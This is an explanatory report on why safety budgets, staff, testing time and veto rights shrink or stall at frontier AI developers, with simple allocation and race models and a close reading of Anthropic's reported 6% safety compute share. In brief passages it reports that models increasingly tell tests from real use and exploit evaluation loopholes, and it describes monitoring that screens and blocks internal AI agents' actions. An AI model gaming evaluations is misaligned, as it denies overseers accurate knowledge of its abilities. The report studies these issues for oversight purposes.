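# Why safety budgets shrink or stall inside frontier AI developers

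## What safety resources are and how they shrink

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best known. Besides the teams that make models more capable and sell access to them, these companies employ people to find out what harm the models could do and to reduce it. That work includes checking whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and screening users' requests for misuse.

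Developers largely decide for themselves how much safety work to do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, found that most measures for managing AI risk remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law. A company can withdraw resources it has committed voluntarily. Journalists and former employees have described several occasions on which a developer did so, though the developers dispute some of those accounts.

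### Staff, compute, testing time and decision rights

Safety resources are the staff, compute, testing time and decision rights that a developer devotes to finding and reducing harm from its models. One example of safety staff is OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

Compute is the chip time a company uses to train, study and run models. Safety researchers need it for experiments, and developers also use it to run classifiers, which are programs that monitor for misuse while customers use the product. A team that keeps all its people but loses its compute can do much less. Compute is also a poor substitute for people. Anthropic cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips, Business Today reported in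 *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026).

Testing time is the period before release when staff or outside evaluators can probe a nearly finished model. Before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute tested a near-final version, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, made an initial exploration. A commenter in the forum thread *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred that the British testers had only shallow access, and warned that users with far more time might bring out dangerous abilities that such testers miss. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluations. A developer that keeps its testing period constant may therefore get less assurance from it each year.

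Decision rights are the power to delay, restrict or stop a model. Developers usually set them out in a safety framework, a published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, released in February 2026. He thought the few commitments that mattered most included points at which the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body set up to hold the company to its mission) can veto a big advance in capability. He added that the arrangement rests on trust because Anthropic can change the framework at any time. A veto costs almost nothing to maintain and appears in no budget, so its loss is harder to see from outside than a round of resignations.

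### Cut, falling share, stall and absorption

News reports use "cuts" for several events. In an absolute cut, a developer has fewer safety staff, chips or testing days than before. In a falling share, safety resources shrink as a fraction of a stated total, such as all research compute, which can happen even while the absolute amount rises. In a stall, safety resources stay level while the rest of the company grows, so their share falls. In absorption, a developer breaks up a separate safety team and moves its people and duties to other teams, which may leave every post and chip in place. "Retrenchment" means a fall in safety resources, but it is ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether the absolute amount or the share fell.

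Reports about OpenAI's Preparedness team in August 2026 show how absorbing a team can be confused with cutting staff. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), relaying the details for the technology site The Next Web in *OpenAI preparedness team*, wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. By that account, the team was absorbed, but Engadget wrote of "staff cuts" in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

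OpenAI rejects the Financial Times account. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated hers on 18 August, and she wrote that no one disputed the assignment of duties to senior staff in existing teams. The disagreement seems to be over whether staff spread across existing teams still form a team of their own.

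Absorption can do harm even when the headcount survives. There is a reasonable case for it, since specialists who sit beside the engineers building a model learn of problems sooner and can get them fixed. But Constantin objected that no single team now has the whole picture. Outsiders also lose a team whose size they could track, so if a developer later moves a few of the absorbed specialists to product work, reporters have no headcount to compare.

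The size of a safety share also depends on the total it is measured against. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed that developers publish how they divide their compute, and illustrated the format with an invented disclosure. In it, research that makes models more capable takes 64% of all compute, research with minimal effect on capability takes 4%, and classifiers against misuse take another 4%. The rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the non-capability research counts as safety work, which is generous, the company could truthfully report a safety share of 4% of all compute, about 6% of research compute, or 8% of all compute with the classifiers included. A company can also measure the share against the compute it has at a fixed date, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

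The choice of measure matters even more when a company is growing fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a year earlier, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were both adding compute faster than the world as a whole. In a company growing like that, safety spending can reach a record high, as an executive might boast, while its share of the total shrinks, as a researcher might complain.

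### Five proposed causes

Observers have offered five main explanations for why safety resources shrink or stall. When developers compete to release models, each week of testing and each chip used for safety puts a developer further behind its rivals. The need for revenue and funding shifts staff and compute towards products that customers pay for and investors value. Safety work loses its defenders in budget decisions when leaders leave. Changes in corporate structure, such as a new legal form or board, alter who can overrule a commercial plan. Leaders also change their beliefs about risk and come to think that less safety work is worth doing.

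### A simple allocation model

A simple invented model helps show how these causes differ and where they look alike. No developer has published a rule of this kind.

Suppose that a company has a quantity of compute C and splits it between capability work K and safety work S, so that K + S = C. It chooses the split that maximises

a·ln(K) + b·ln(S)

where ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are the weights that the company's decision-makers put on capability and on safety. The logarithm gives each kind of work diminishing returns: the first chips do the most good and each further chip does less. One more unit of compute adds a/K to the total if it goes to capability work and b/S if it goes to safety work. The company gains by moving compute towards whichever is larger, and it stops when a/K = b/S. Putting K = C − S into that equation gives S = C·b/(a+b). The safety share is therefore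 b/(a+b), whatever the size of C.

If a = 94 and b = 6, safety's share is 6%, which happens to match what Anthropic reported for its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If rivalry then raises a by half, to 141, the share falls to 6/147, or about 4.1%. Whether the amount of safety compute also falls depends on how much total compute grows.

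| Case | a | b | C | Safety share | Safety compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 94 | 6 | 100 | 6.0% | 6.0 |
| Rivalry raises a by half, no growth | 141 | 6 | 100 | 4.1% | 4.1 |
| Same rivalry, C grows by 47% | 141 | 6 | 147 | 4.1% | 6.0 |
| Same rivalry, C doubles | 141 | 6 | 200 | 4.1% | 8.2 |
| Leaders' concern about risk falls by a third, no growth | 94 | 4 | 100 | 4.1% | 4.1 |

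The effect of this pressure on safety compute depends on how quickly the company adds chips. If total compute doesn't grow, safety compute falls by about a third in absolute terms. If total compute grows by 47%, safety compute stalls. If total compute doubles, safety compute grows by about 36% even as its share falls, while capability compute rises from 94 to about 192.

Competition and revenue both raise a, because each makes additional capability worth more to the company. Beliefs about risk change b. Departures and corporate structure affect whose a and b count, so they can change safety's share without changing anyone's views. For example, an executive might want to give safety 3% of compute, and a safety leader 18%. If the executive's view carries four-fifths of the weight and each person's a and b add up to 100, the company settles on 6%. If the safety leader then resigns and nobody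 with similar views takes the position, the share drops to 3%, even though everyone who remains cares about safety as much as before. A new board or a new class of shareholder can also shift the weights.

The last row of the table shows that raising a by half and cutting b by a third produce the same safety share, because the share depends only on the ratio between the two weights. Even with a perfect record of a developer's safety share, an outside observer could not tell from that record whether the developer's leaders faced more pressure or worried less.

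The model also covers only compute, so it cannot represent a veto or a testing deadline. Its result that the share does not depend on C follows from the choice of logarithms. If some safety tasks need a fixed amount of compute per model, a company that doubles in size can meet the same need with a smaller share, and the decline would not be a sign of neglect. The model omits outside rules as well. A law or a binding safety framework would set a minimum for S that competition could not lower, whereas a company can remove a minimum it set voluntarily.

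The most serious omission is work that serves both safety and capability. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. If a fraction t of every unit of safety compute also counts as capability work, the best safety share for the company becomes b/(a+b) divided by (1−t), so a t of one half raises it from 6% to 12%. This overlap protects a safety budget, but it probably also changes what the budget is used for. A company under pressure has reason to favour safety projects that improve the product over those that only reduce harm, so the second group can shrink while the total holds steady.

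Overlap between safety and capability work also makes measured shares uncertain. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capability as capability compute, even if it also makes models safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026) deliberately lean the same way in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, arguing that the boundary is too fuzzy for exact classification and that wrongly labelling harmless work as capability work is the more acceptable error. This rule suits their goal of limiting the speed of AI progress, but it underestimates safety effort and will show a fall whenever researchers move from pure safety projects to mixed ones. Companies that classify their own work are tempted to label capability work as safety work instead, and Dean and Larsen list the misclassification of capability compute among the loopholes that most concern them.

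### Telling the causes apart

Several causes tend to occur together, as they did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. ETV Bharat reported in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) that the company had recently lost its safety leader, its ethics chief and its chief futurist, was preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, and faced a rival, Anthropic, whose revenue was reportedly growing faster. Its chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer had also left, so the departures were not limited to safety. These facts could support almost any explanation of the Preparedness change. Four kinds of evidence help narrow down the cause.

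The order of events can rule out some causes. A resignation that follows a cut did not cause it, and may be an effect of it (reverse causation). But public dates are often too close together to rule out either explanation. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported Johannes Heidecke's departure and the merger of safety with research together, and the timing is compatible with either having prompted the other.

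Timing is also weak evidence of why a company dropped a safety commitment. In *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026), the newsletter Tech Trenches compared Anthropic's valuations when it made and dropped its promise to pause development if safety fell behind. Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise in 2023, and it dropped the promise in February 2026, the month of a funding round at $380 billion. The writer expressly declined to claim that one caused the other. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave competition as the reason, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The timing fits his explanation about as well as it fits a financial one.

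Comparing companies can help separate causes that affect every frontier developer at once, such as rivalry, from those that affect only one, such as a resignation or a new legal form. If safety shares fell everywhere in the same months, local explanations would look weak. If they fell only at a company that had just replaced its board, rivalry would look like a weak explanation. However, there are few companies to compare and hardly any common figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes compute allocation among three measures meant to help the public follow developers, but Business Today noted that the industry has no standard method for producing them.

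Internal documents come closest to showing motive. A budget, board paper or memo from the time of a decision can record what the decision-makers were weighing before anyone had to explain it to the press. Outsiders rarely see these documents, and usually only on the company's terms. In 2026 Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff for a study of how fast Anthropic's development was accelerating. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Share sales may also make internal information public, because a company must file a registration document, the S-1, with the securities regulator before selling shares to the American public. False statements in an S-1 carry legal liability, which is why Dean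 and Larsen want compute disclosures to go into financial filings.

Cases where a cause was present and no cut followed are easy to overlook, because a team that keeps its budget is rarely reported on. Leaving them out is misleading, since commercial pressure is nearly always present and anyone who studies only the cuts will find it behind each one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), relayed an exchange that includes some possible cases of this kind. Answering the critic Nathan Calvin, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei listed decisions such as delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological content aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepted that these decisions had involved substantial sacrifices, though he thought other considerations had forced the company to make several of them. Calvin's own list included the weakened scaling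 policy and heavy internal spending on faster AI research. Amodei's examples are self-reported and concern individual decisions, not budgets, so they cannot show that Anthropic maintained its safety resources. They are still evidence against the view that a developer under strong competitive pressure will always compromise on safety.

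## How much developers spend on safety, as far as outsiders can tell

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July went to safety work. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was about 12%. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams and have them monitor measures like these. Until those evaluators report, Anthropic is the only source for the 6% figure.

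### What the 6% covers

The result depends heavily on which projects count as safety work. Soni reported for Reuters that Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, and called its figures conservative for that reason. This implies that a project that mainly serves safety counts as safety work even if it also improves the model. Under Dean and Larsen's stricter rule, that project would count as capability work.

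The reported safety share depends heavily on how mixed projects are counted. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute: 3 on pure safety, 3 on projects that mainly help safety but slightly help capability, 6 on projects that help both equally, and 88 on capability. Under Anthropic's rule, the first two categories count as safety, for a share of 6%. Under Dean and Larsen's, only the first counts, for a share of 3%. A company that also counted the projects that help both equally could report 12%.

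The total is compute for research and development, which presumably excludes the chips that answer customers' requests. It would then also exclude the classifiers that screen those requests for misuse, so a developer could double its spending on misuse screening without changing the share.

Monitoring a company's own AI agents is harder to classify. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Anthropic screens each action before it goes ahead. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and passes about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, Business Today reported. All this takes compute, which a company could reasonably count either as safety spending or as a running cost of using agents, since more agents need more monitoring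 just to keep risk at the same level.

The gap between 6% and 12% creates another problem for anyone who wants to follow the figure over time. Let w be the fraction of research compute that goes to AI-run research, and x the safety share in the rest. If the AI-run research is part of the total that Anthropic measured, then

0.12w + x(1 − w) = 0.06.

Because x cannot be negative, w is at most one half. If w is a quarter, x is 4%. If AI then takes over more of the work and w rises to one half, while the two separate shares stay at 12% and 4%, the overall share rises from 6% to 8%. An increase of that size in Anthropic's next report could therefore come entirely from automation, without either kind of research becoming more focused on safety.

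Some press coverage changed both what the figures measured and the total they were a share of. Ghaffary reported in Bloomberg (*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*) that 6% to 12% of the company's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. A reader would take this as a share of all Anthropic's chips, and would probably think "safety monitoring" meant staff watching models for bad behaviour. The two numbers also look like the ends of a range, but each is a share of a different total.

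### Why one week may mislead

Research compute use is uneven. A large training run can occupy a big part of a company's chips for weeks, and safety testing tends to bunch up before a release. If the invented company above, which uses 6 of its 100 units for safety, halted a 40-unit training run and left those chips idle, safety's share of the compute in use would rise from 6% to 10% with no additional safety research.

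Anthropic has made at least one such decision, delaying the training of a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The delay may have affected the July sample, depending on when it happened. Anthropic expects its measures to shift if developers agree to slow down together. A higher safety share after such an agreement might mean only that capability work had shrunk.

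Ordinary variation would also hide a real change. Suppose the weekly share typically strays from its average by 2 percentage points (its standard deviation). The difference between two single weeks then has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, so a drop from 6% to 4% would be unremarkable. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, which would supply 13 readings in half a year. The difference between two half-year averages would then have a standard deviation of 2 × √(2/13), or about 0.8 points, and the same drop would stand out. This calculation is optimistic because it treats the readings as independent, whereas a two-month training run affects four of them in a row.

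### From a percentage to dollars

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its share sale, provides the dollar figures that the September post lacks. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion for serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Tom's Hardware allowed up to $0.64 billion for free Claude users and estimated that the remainder, at least $5.93 billion, went to training, research and internal use.

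Six per cent of $5.93 billion is about $360 million, which is an order-of-magnitude estimate for six months of safety compute, excluding salaries. That is roughly 2% of Anthropic's revenue in the same period. It is also about four-fifths of the $433 million that Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives for Anthropic's spending on all compute in 2023.

The estimate changes considerably with the total, as the table shows. The last two rows follow Ghaffary's wording literally.

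| Compute included | Amount, first half of 2026 | Share applied | Implied safety compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, research and internal use (lower estimate) | $5.93bn | 6% | $0.36bn |
| Everything except the cost of serving customers | $6.57bn | 6% | $0.39bn |
| All compute | $8.95bn | 6% | $0.54bn |
| All compute | $8.95bn | 12% | $1.07bn |

The highest figure is three times the lowest, and all four start from the same measurement at the same company.

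Even the first row combines sources that do not strictly match, since the filing covers January to June and the sample week fell in July. Tom's Hardware calculated its $5.93 billion by subtraction, so the figure includes any use of Claude by Anthropic's staff, such as lawyers or salespeople, that the company may not count as research. It may also include the cost of chips that Anthropic left idle.

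The units also differ, since Anthropic measured a share of compute and the filing records dollars. The company uses chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, under contracts with different prices. If safety researchers mostly get older, cheaper chips, 6% of the compute would account for less than 6% of the spending. If they rely on short-term capacity, which costs Anthropic more per unit, it would account for more. The calculation is precise enough to show that safety compute cost hundreds of millions of dollars over the half-year, rather than tens of millions or several billion, but far too rough to detect a cut of a fifth.

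Tom's Hardware lists the main costs in Anthropic's IPO filing as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety is not listed separately, and safety research would fall mostly under research and development. Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared by all workloads, and Tom's Hardware found no disclosure of how the company decides the split. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives figures from the prospectus on revenue, contracts and staff productivity, but none for safety spending. However, the prospectus is nearly 440 pages long, so the absence of a safety spending figure from press coverage is weak evidence that Anthropic does not report one.

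Amendments to the filing can add newer financial results. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz expected the next amendment to include third-quarter results, and Mint had already reported revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Outsiders could use new compute totals to update the $0.36 billion figure, but only by assuming that the July share had not changed.

The September post and the S-1 are also written for different readers. Anthropic published the post for the public and governments, days after its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. A high safety share reassures those readers, but investors may regard the same spending as a cost. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company in the S-1 and playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Legal liability for false statements makes the filing's totals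 more trustworthy than a blog post, but it does not oblige the company to give safety the same prominence in both.

### Counting people

Compute figures don't capture work that depends on researchers' time, so a headcount would be a useful check. Outsiders can estimate the size of Anthropic's whole workforce from its revenue, which Mint reported as $6.6 million per employee over the latest 12 months. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone, which implies an average of at least 5,000 employees at that rate.

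Dividing those employees into safety and other staff is much harder. One per cent of 5,000 is 50 people, about the size of a large team. A company could quickly add several points to its safety share by counting its information-security engineers or the staff who handle abusive accounts. Absorption makes the count even more uncertain, because a biologist who tests models for weapons risk may spend the rest of the week improving the models' answers to biology questions.

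A survey of working time would measure such mixed jobs better than a headcount. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed tracking how researchers allocate their time, along with the capital share of AI research spending, and urged companies and third parties to start. The paper is mainly concerned with the effects of automating AI research, including whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. But the data on researchers' time would also show whether safety specialists who had moved into product teams still did safety work. Companies would have to collect the data honestly, and researchers who want to look cooperative have reason to overstate their safety hours.

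Automation also weakens the link between staff numbers and effort. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. If a safety team loses five people and gains several hundred agents, its capacity may have grown, but those five may just as well have been the people who knew which experiments were worth running. Nobody can tell from headcount or compute spending alone whether the team can do more than before, which is a good reason to publish both.

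Job advertisements are the easiest staffing evidence to obtain. Epoch AI archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings daily, so a researcher can calculate what share of openings mention safety and see when a type of job disappears. The daily record can help settle disputes about timing, such as whether a company stopped advertising for a team before the team's leader resigned.

Job postings measure a wish to hire, however, and they can increase while a team shrinks. If ten members of a 40-person safety team resign and the company advertises for replacements, the archive will show a burst of safety postings at a team that has just lost a quarter of its staff. A posting may disappear because somebody took the job or because a manager cancelled it. One posting can cover several hires, and transfers between teams may never produce a posting. The archive is most useful for checking a specific claim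 about a specific team, and is a poor way to estimate how many people work on safety.

### Comparing developers

Anthropic's 6% would be comparable with a figure from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI only if both figures used the same definition of safety work and were shares of the same kind of total. Anthropic has suggested that other developers regularly publish similar measurements, but has acknowledged that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

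Outsiders can learn only a limited amount about safety spending from company accounts. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share sale, but Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does not expect the sale this year, so investors cannot yet use a public prospectus to compare its compute bill with Anthropic's. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI teams and xAI each belong to a larger company with other businesses. Dividing an estimate of DeepMind's safety spending by Alphabet's entire research budget would give a tiny percentage, mostly because Alphabet also pays for research on phones, advertising and self-driving cars.

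OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% is easy to misread next to Anthropic's 6%, because it was 20% of a fixed starting amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If its compute grew at the same rate, 20% of the starting amount would be less than 7% of the total after one year and less than 1% after three. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise and still ended up with a smaller share than Anthropic reported.

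Estimates without a stated method deserve little weight. When a former employee or an analyst says that a developer spends "2% on safety", the figure might be a share of staff, research compute, all compute or the whole budget, and it might or might not include misuse screening. Without those details, nobody can reproduce the estimate or tell whether a later estimate of 1% reflects a cut or a stricter definition. A former employee may still be an excellent witness to a particular event, such as a manager refusing a request for chips, but few employees see the records needed to work out the company-wide share.

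Dean and Larsen describe a method that a company could use and disclose. The company would log every computing job with its owner, chip type and duration, convert the different chips into a common unit, and have both AI and people classify the research jobs. It would estimate idle capacity separately. An outside auditor would check the result, and the company would publish short descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. The random sample is especially useful because readers could judge whether the projects looked like safety work.

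Precision would remain a problem even then. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could keep the error to around 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, the uncertainty would be as large as the entire safety share that Anthropic reported for its research. That margin may be acceptable for catching large hidden capability projects, which is the procedure's aim, but tracking a safety budget requires a much smaller one.

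### Whether the record can show a fall

Anthropic's measurement covers one week, so it cannot show a trend. Soni reported that the company will publish its new measures regularly, and a year of consistent readings would be an improvement. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first of a planned annual series. It assesses progress towards goals such as solving the technical problems of AI safety. Progress towards a goal doesn't measure the resources spent on it, since either can rise while the other falls.

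The longer records do not measure safety spending. Epoch AI's compute figures for Anthropic go back to 2023 but cover total spending, and its detailed job archive covers hiring. The S-1 figures that Tom's Hardware tabulated allow a comparison between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, but they do not list safety separately either.

Those totals make it unlikely that Anthropic's absolute spending on safety compute fell between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, unless the July week was very unrepresentative. Tom's Hardware estimated that training, research and internal use cost at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025, about a fifth of the figure a year later. If safety compute cost $0.36 billion in the first half of 2026, spending on it fell only if it had taken up more than 30% of the 2025 amount. That would be five times the share Anthropic has since reported, and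 well above even OpenAI's 20% pledge.

Safety's share of research compute may still have fallen. If safety had taken 10% of Anthropic's research compute in early 2025, the company would have spent $0.12 billion on it. Spending would then have tripled by 2026 while the share fell to 6%. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a safety budget that only triples loses a quarter of its share of the total each year.

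The public figures are therefore not enough to establish that a developer has cut its overall safety spending, or that safety has kept pace with everything else, as a company might claim. Dated documents and witnesses can establish narrower claims, such as that a company closed a team, missed a compute pledge or shortened a testing period, even when nobody knows its total safety budget.

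## Competition to release models sooner

Each day that a developer holds back a finished model, it loses customers to rivals, and a model that would have led the field in May may only match it by June. These losses grow when a rival launches, but further testing remains just as useful.

Testing is the last step before release, so delays in earlier steps cut into the time for it. Suppose a company plans 24 weeks of training and six weeks of testing before a fixed launch date. If training overruns by four weeks, or 17%, and the launch date stays the same, the testers lose two-thirds of their time. This can happen without any executive deciding that safety matters less, because nobody is willing to move the date.

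Frequent launches also take safety staff away from longer projects. The specialists who test a model may have to write its published safety report, adjust its misuse filters and deal with problems in the first days after release. If each launch takes a safety team six weeks, two launches a year leave it 40 weeks for research, and six leave it 16.

Adding staff or compute cannot fully make up for lost testing time, because some steps have to run in order. Testers may need to retrain a model on biology data, ask experts to grade its answers, wait for engineers to fix any problems, and then check the fix. Headcount and yearly safety compute can also stay level while the testing period for each model shrinks, so the loss would not show up in either figure. A developer can restore a full testing period with its next model, but a team that has broken up may take years to rebuild.

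### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal version of the argument. It models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

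Armstrong and colleagues give a team a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. They call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is the added risk of disaster, ε, times the 1/n chance that the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), but if μ is larger than en, teams choose full safety (s = 1). Safety falls as n rises because each team is less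 likely to win, so its own precautions are less likely to matter.

If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e. Above that level the runner-up does better by overtaking, so Δ/e is the most safety the leader can choose and still win.

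The table applies these formulas, and the one for teams that know only their own capability, to μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row, and the risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. But Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

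With e = 1, a leader whose advantage shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2 cuts its safety from 0.8 to 0.2. Outsiders can test this result by checking whether the leading developer cuts safety when the runner-up catches up.

The model's main weakness is that it treats the race as a single contest with one decisive winner. The stakes are lower for companies that release a new AI system every few months, since a developer that loses one launch loses some sales and can compete again at the next. The model also leaves out customers, who might prefer a safer product.

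### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the separate reasons for racing. In its model, three companies each choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research during a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research gets 5% of compute throughout, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any company wipes out what all three stood to gain. A company that arrives early has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

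Gan measures the incentive to race by a hurdle, which is the reduction in total hazard that would persuade a company to accept one more month of delay. For an industry under a common rule, the hurdle is only the monthly discount rate r, the cost of receiving money later. For each of N racing companies it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Discounting supplies 0.25 points of that. Another 0.5 points arise because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The contest for the prize supplies the remaining 7.5.

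In the main scenario Gan modelled, racing companies finish the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%. Gan took the 75% assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also ran the model with 25%.

How much competition contributes to the gap between racing and a common rule depends on which force one removes first, because the forces multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every private gain from speed, including the gain from competition, were three times as large.

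| Contest's share of the gap in catastrophe risk | 75% scenario | 25% scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Remove the hazard externality first | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

These percentages rest on Gan's assumption that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, not on measurements of the AI industry. Gan set κ to whatever value produced that share. The exercise shows how strong the contest must be if companies race that fast for the reasons in the model. If the assumed chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, no value of κ yields a 50% research share. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, though the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than the one for AI in general.

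The model holds the safety share fixed, so it does not account for why a company would cut it. But under the model, a company can lose safety by moving faster, even if the share stays the same. At Gan's rate of learning, with 5% of compute devoted to safety, 18 months of safety research reduce the danger of the final AI model to about 21% of what it would be without the knowledge from that research, and 69 months reduce it to about 0.3%.

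Reserving a fixed share of compute for safety does not remove the pressure to release sooner either. When Gan required every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the companies raised capability research from 50% to 75% of compute by taking the extra from customers. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited speed. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. Its audits may improve safety work, but it does not limit speed.

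A company that slows down alone still reduces risk, but by much less than a common rule would. If one of the three companies adopts the rule's slow pace, its rivals reduce capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the industry achieves 27% of the risk reduction it would get under the rule. An executive could cite that figure as a reason not to go first, or as evidence that going first does considerable good.

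### When safety wins customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reached a more favourable result for competition. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Accidents cost the agencies money, for instance when the model gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The provider and the agencies can both pay for extra safety training. An agency's cost per unit sold is

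a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the agency's own safety data and n is the provider's. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, the penalty for too little safety data is b, and β measures how quickly more data helps. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits each agency's task less well than the agency's own.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. The agency gains from those customers, but the industry as a whole does not, because another agency has lost them. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With β = 1 and four agencies whose services are halfway to being interchangeable, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency aims for about 41% more safety data than the agencies would choose together.

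More competitors do not always bring more safety, because extra competitors also reduce each agency's sales, which leaves it less to gain from lower costs. With the same numbers, each of four agencies aims for about an eighth less safety data than each of two would.

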